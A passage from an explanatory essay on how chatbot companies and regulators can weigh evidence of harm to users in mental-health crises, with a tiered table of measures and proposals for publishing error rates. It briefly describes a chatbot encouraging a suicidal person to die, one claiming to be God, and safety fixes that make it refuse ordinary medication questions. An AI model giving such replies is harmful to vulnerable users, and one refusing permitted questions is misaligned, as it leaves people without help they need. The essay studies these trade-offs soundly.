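However, rates matter again once the company tries to fix the fault. A language model's output varies, so the company can make a dangerous reply rarer but can seldom rule it out. Suppose the chatbot gives such a reply in one of every 10,000 conversations with people in crisis. A mild change cuts this to one in 50,000 but makes the chatbot refuse 1% of ordinary questions about medication. A stricter change cuts it to one in 100,000 but makes the chatbot refuse 10% of those questions, including some from people who urgently need an answer.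 To choose between the changes, the company needs to measure how often each one leads to dangerous replies and how often it leads to refusals of ordinary questions.

Whether a reply is acceptable can also depend on the reader. ChatGPT's claim to be God was harmless when Masley asked for it, but could seriously harm someone who was manic. A company that wants to allow the joke and protect ill users has to distinguish them from users who are joking, and its software will sometimes block a harmless request and sometimes miss an ill user. But no joke or role-play makes it acceptable to encourage a suicidal person to die. A flat prohibition is appropriate there, and the company needs rates only to check how well the prohibition works.

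### What regulators, companies and researchers can do

Regulators can match the cost of a measure to the strength of the evidence. One possible scale would be:

| Evidence | Measures it could justify |
|---|---|
| A few unverified accounts | Asking companies for data; asking new psychiatric patients about chatbot use |
| Detailed cases with logs, and tests that reproduce the fault | Correcting the fault; crisis referrals; break reminders; undoing an update; compulsory yearly counts |
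| A fair comparison that shows a higher risk in some group | Warnings for that group; default limits on long sessions or memory |
| Several such comparisons that agree on a large risk, and evidence that the restriction would reduce it | Barring a group of users; withdrawing a product |

Chatbots are now in the second row. Warnings are in the third because of varenicline. A psychiatrist can advise an individual patient with less evidence, though, because they can discuss what the patient would lose.

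A regulator that acts early should also announce which study would lead it to drop or strengthen the measure, and when it will review the results. The FDA did well to order a trial of varenicline along with the boxed warning, but the warning then stayed for more than seven years. The regulator should study the effects of the measure too. If a state required break reminders, for example, it could introduce them for a random half of users first. The twenty-year argument about antidepressants might have been shorter if the FDA could have phased in its warning region by region.

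Companies could publish their figures on users in distress the way the FDA published its GLP-1 review. The agency gave the number of people in each group, the dates, the source of the records and the comparison drug. A chatbot company could give the number of users flagged, how it defined distress, the period covered, the error rates of the software that flagged them and the same measurements for an earlier model. If a company withholds its error rates, regulators could assume the highest plausible number of real cases until it publishes them. Companies would then gain nothing by withholding bad results and would have a reason to release good ones.

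Researchers who describe a patient can say how they found the case. "One of 300 patients with a first psychosis at our clinic this year, of whom we asked 120 about chatbots" is much more useful than "a patient", even though it still isn't a rate for all users. Researchers who don't know how many patients they saw or asked can say so. The European Medicines Agency's announcement about GLP-1 drugs is a good model. The agency gave the 150 reports and the 20 million patient-years together, and added that the cases might be due to the drugs, the patients' underlying conditions or something else.
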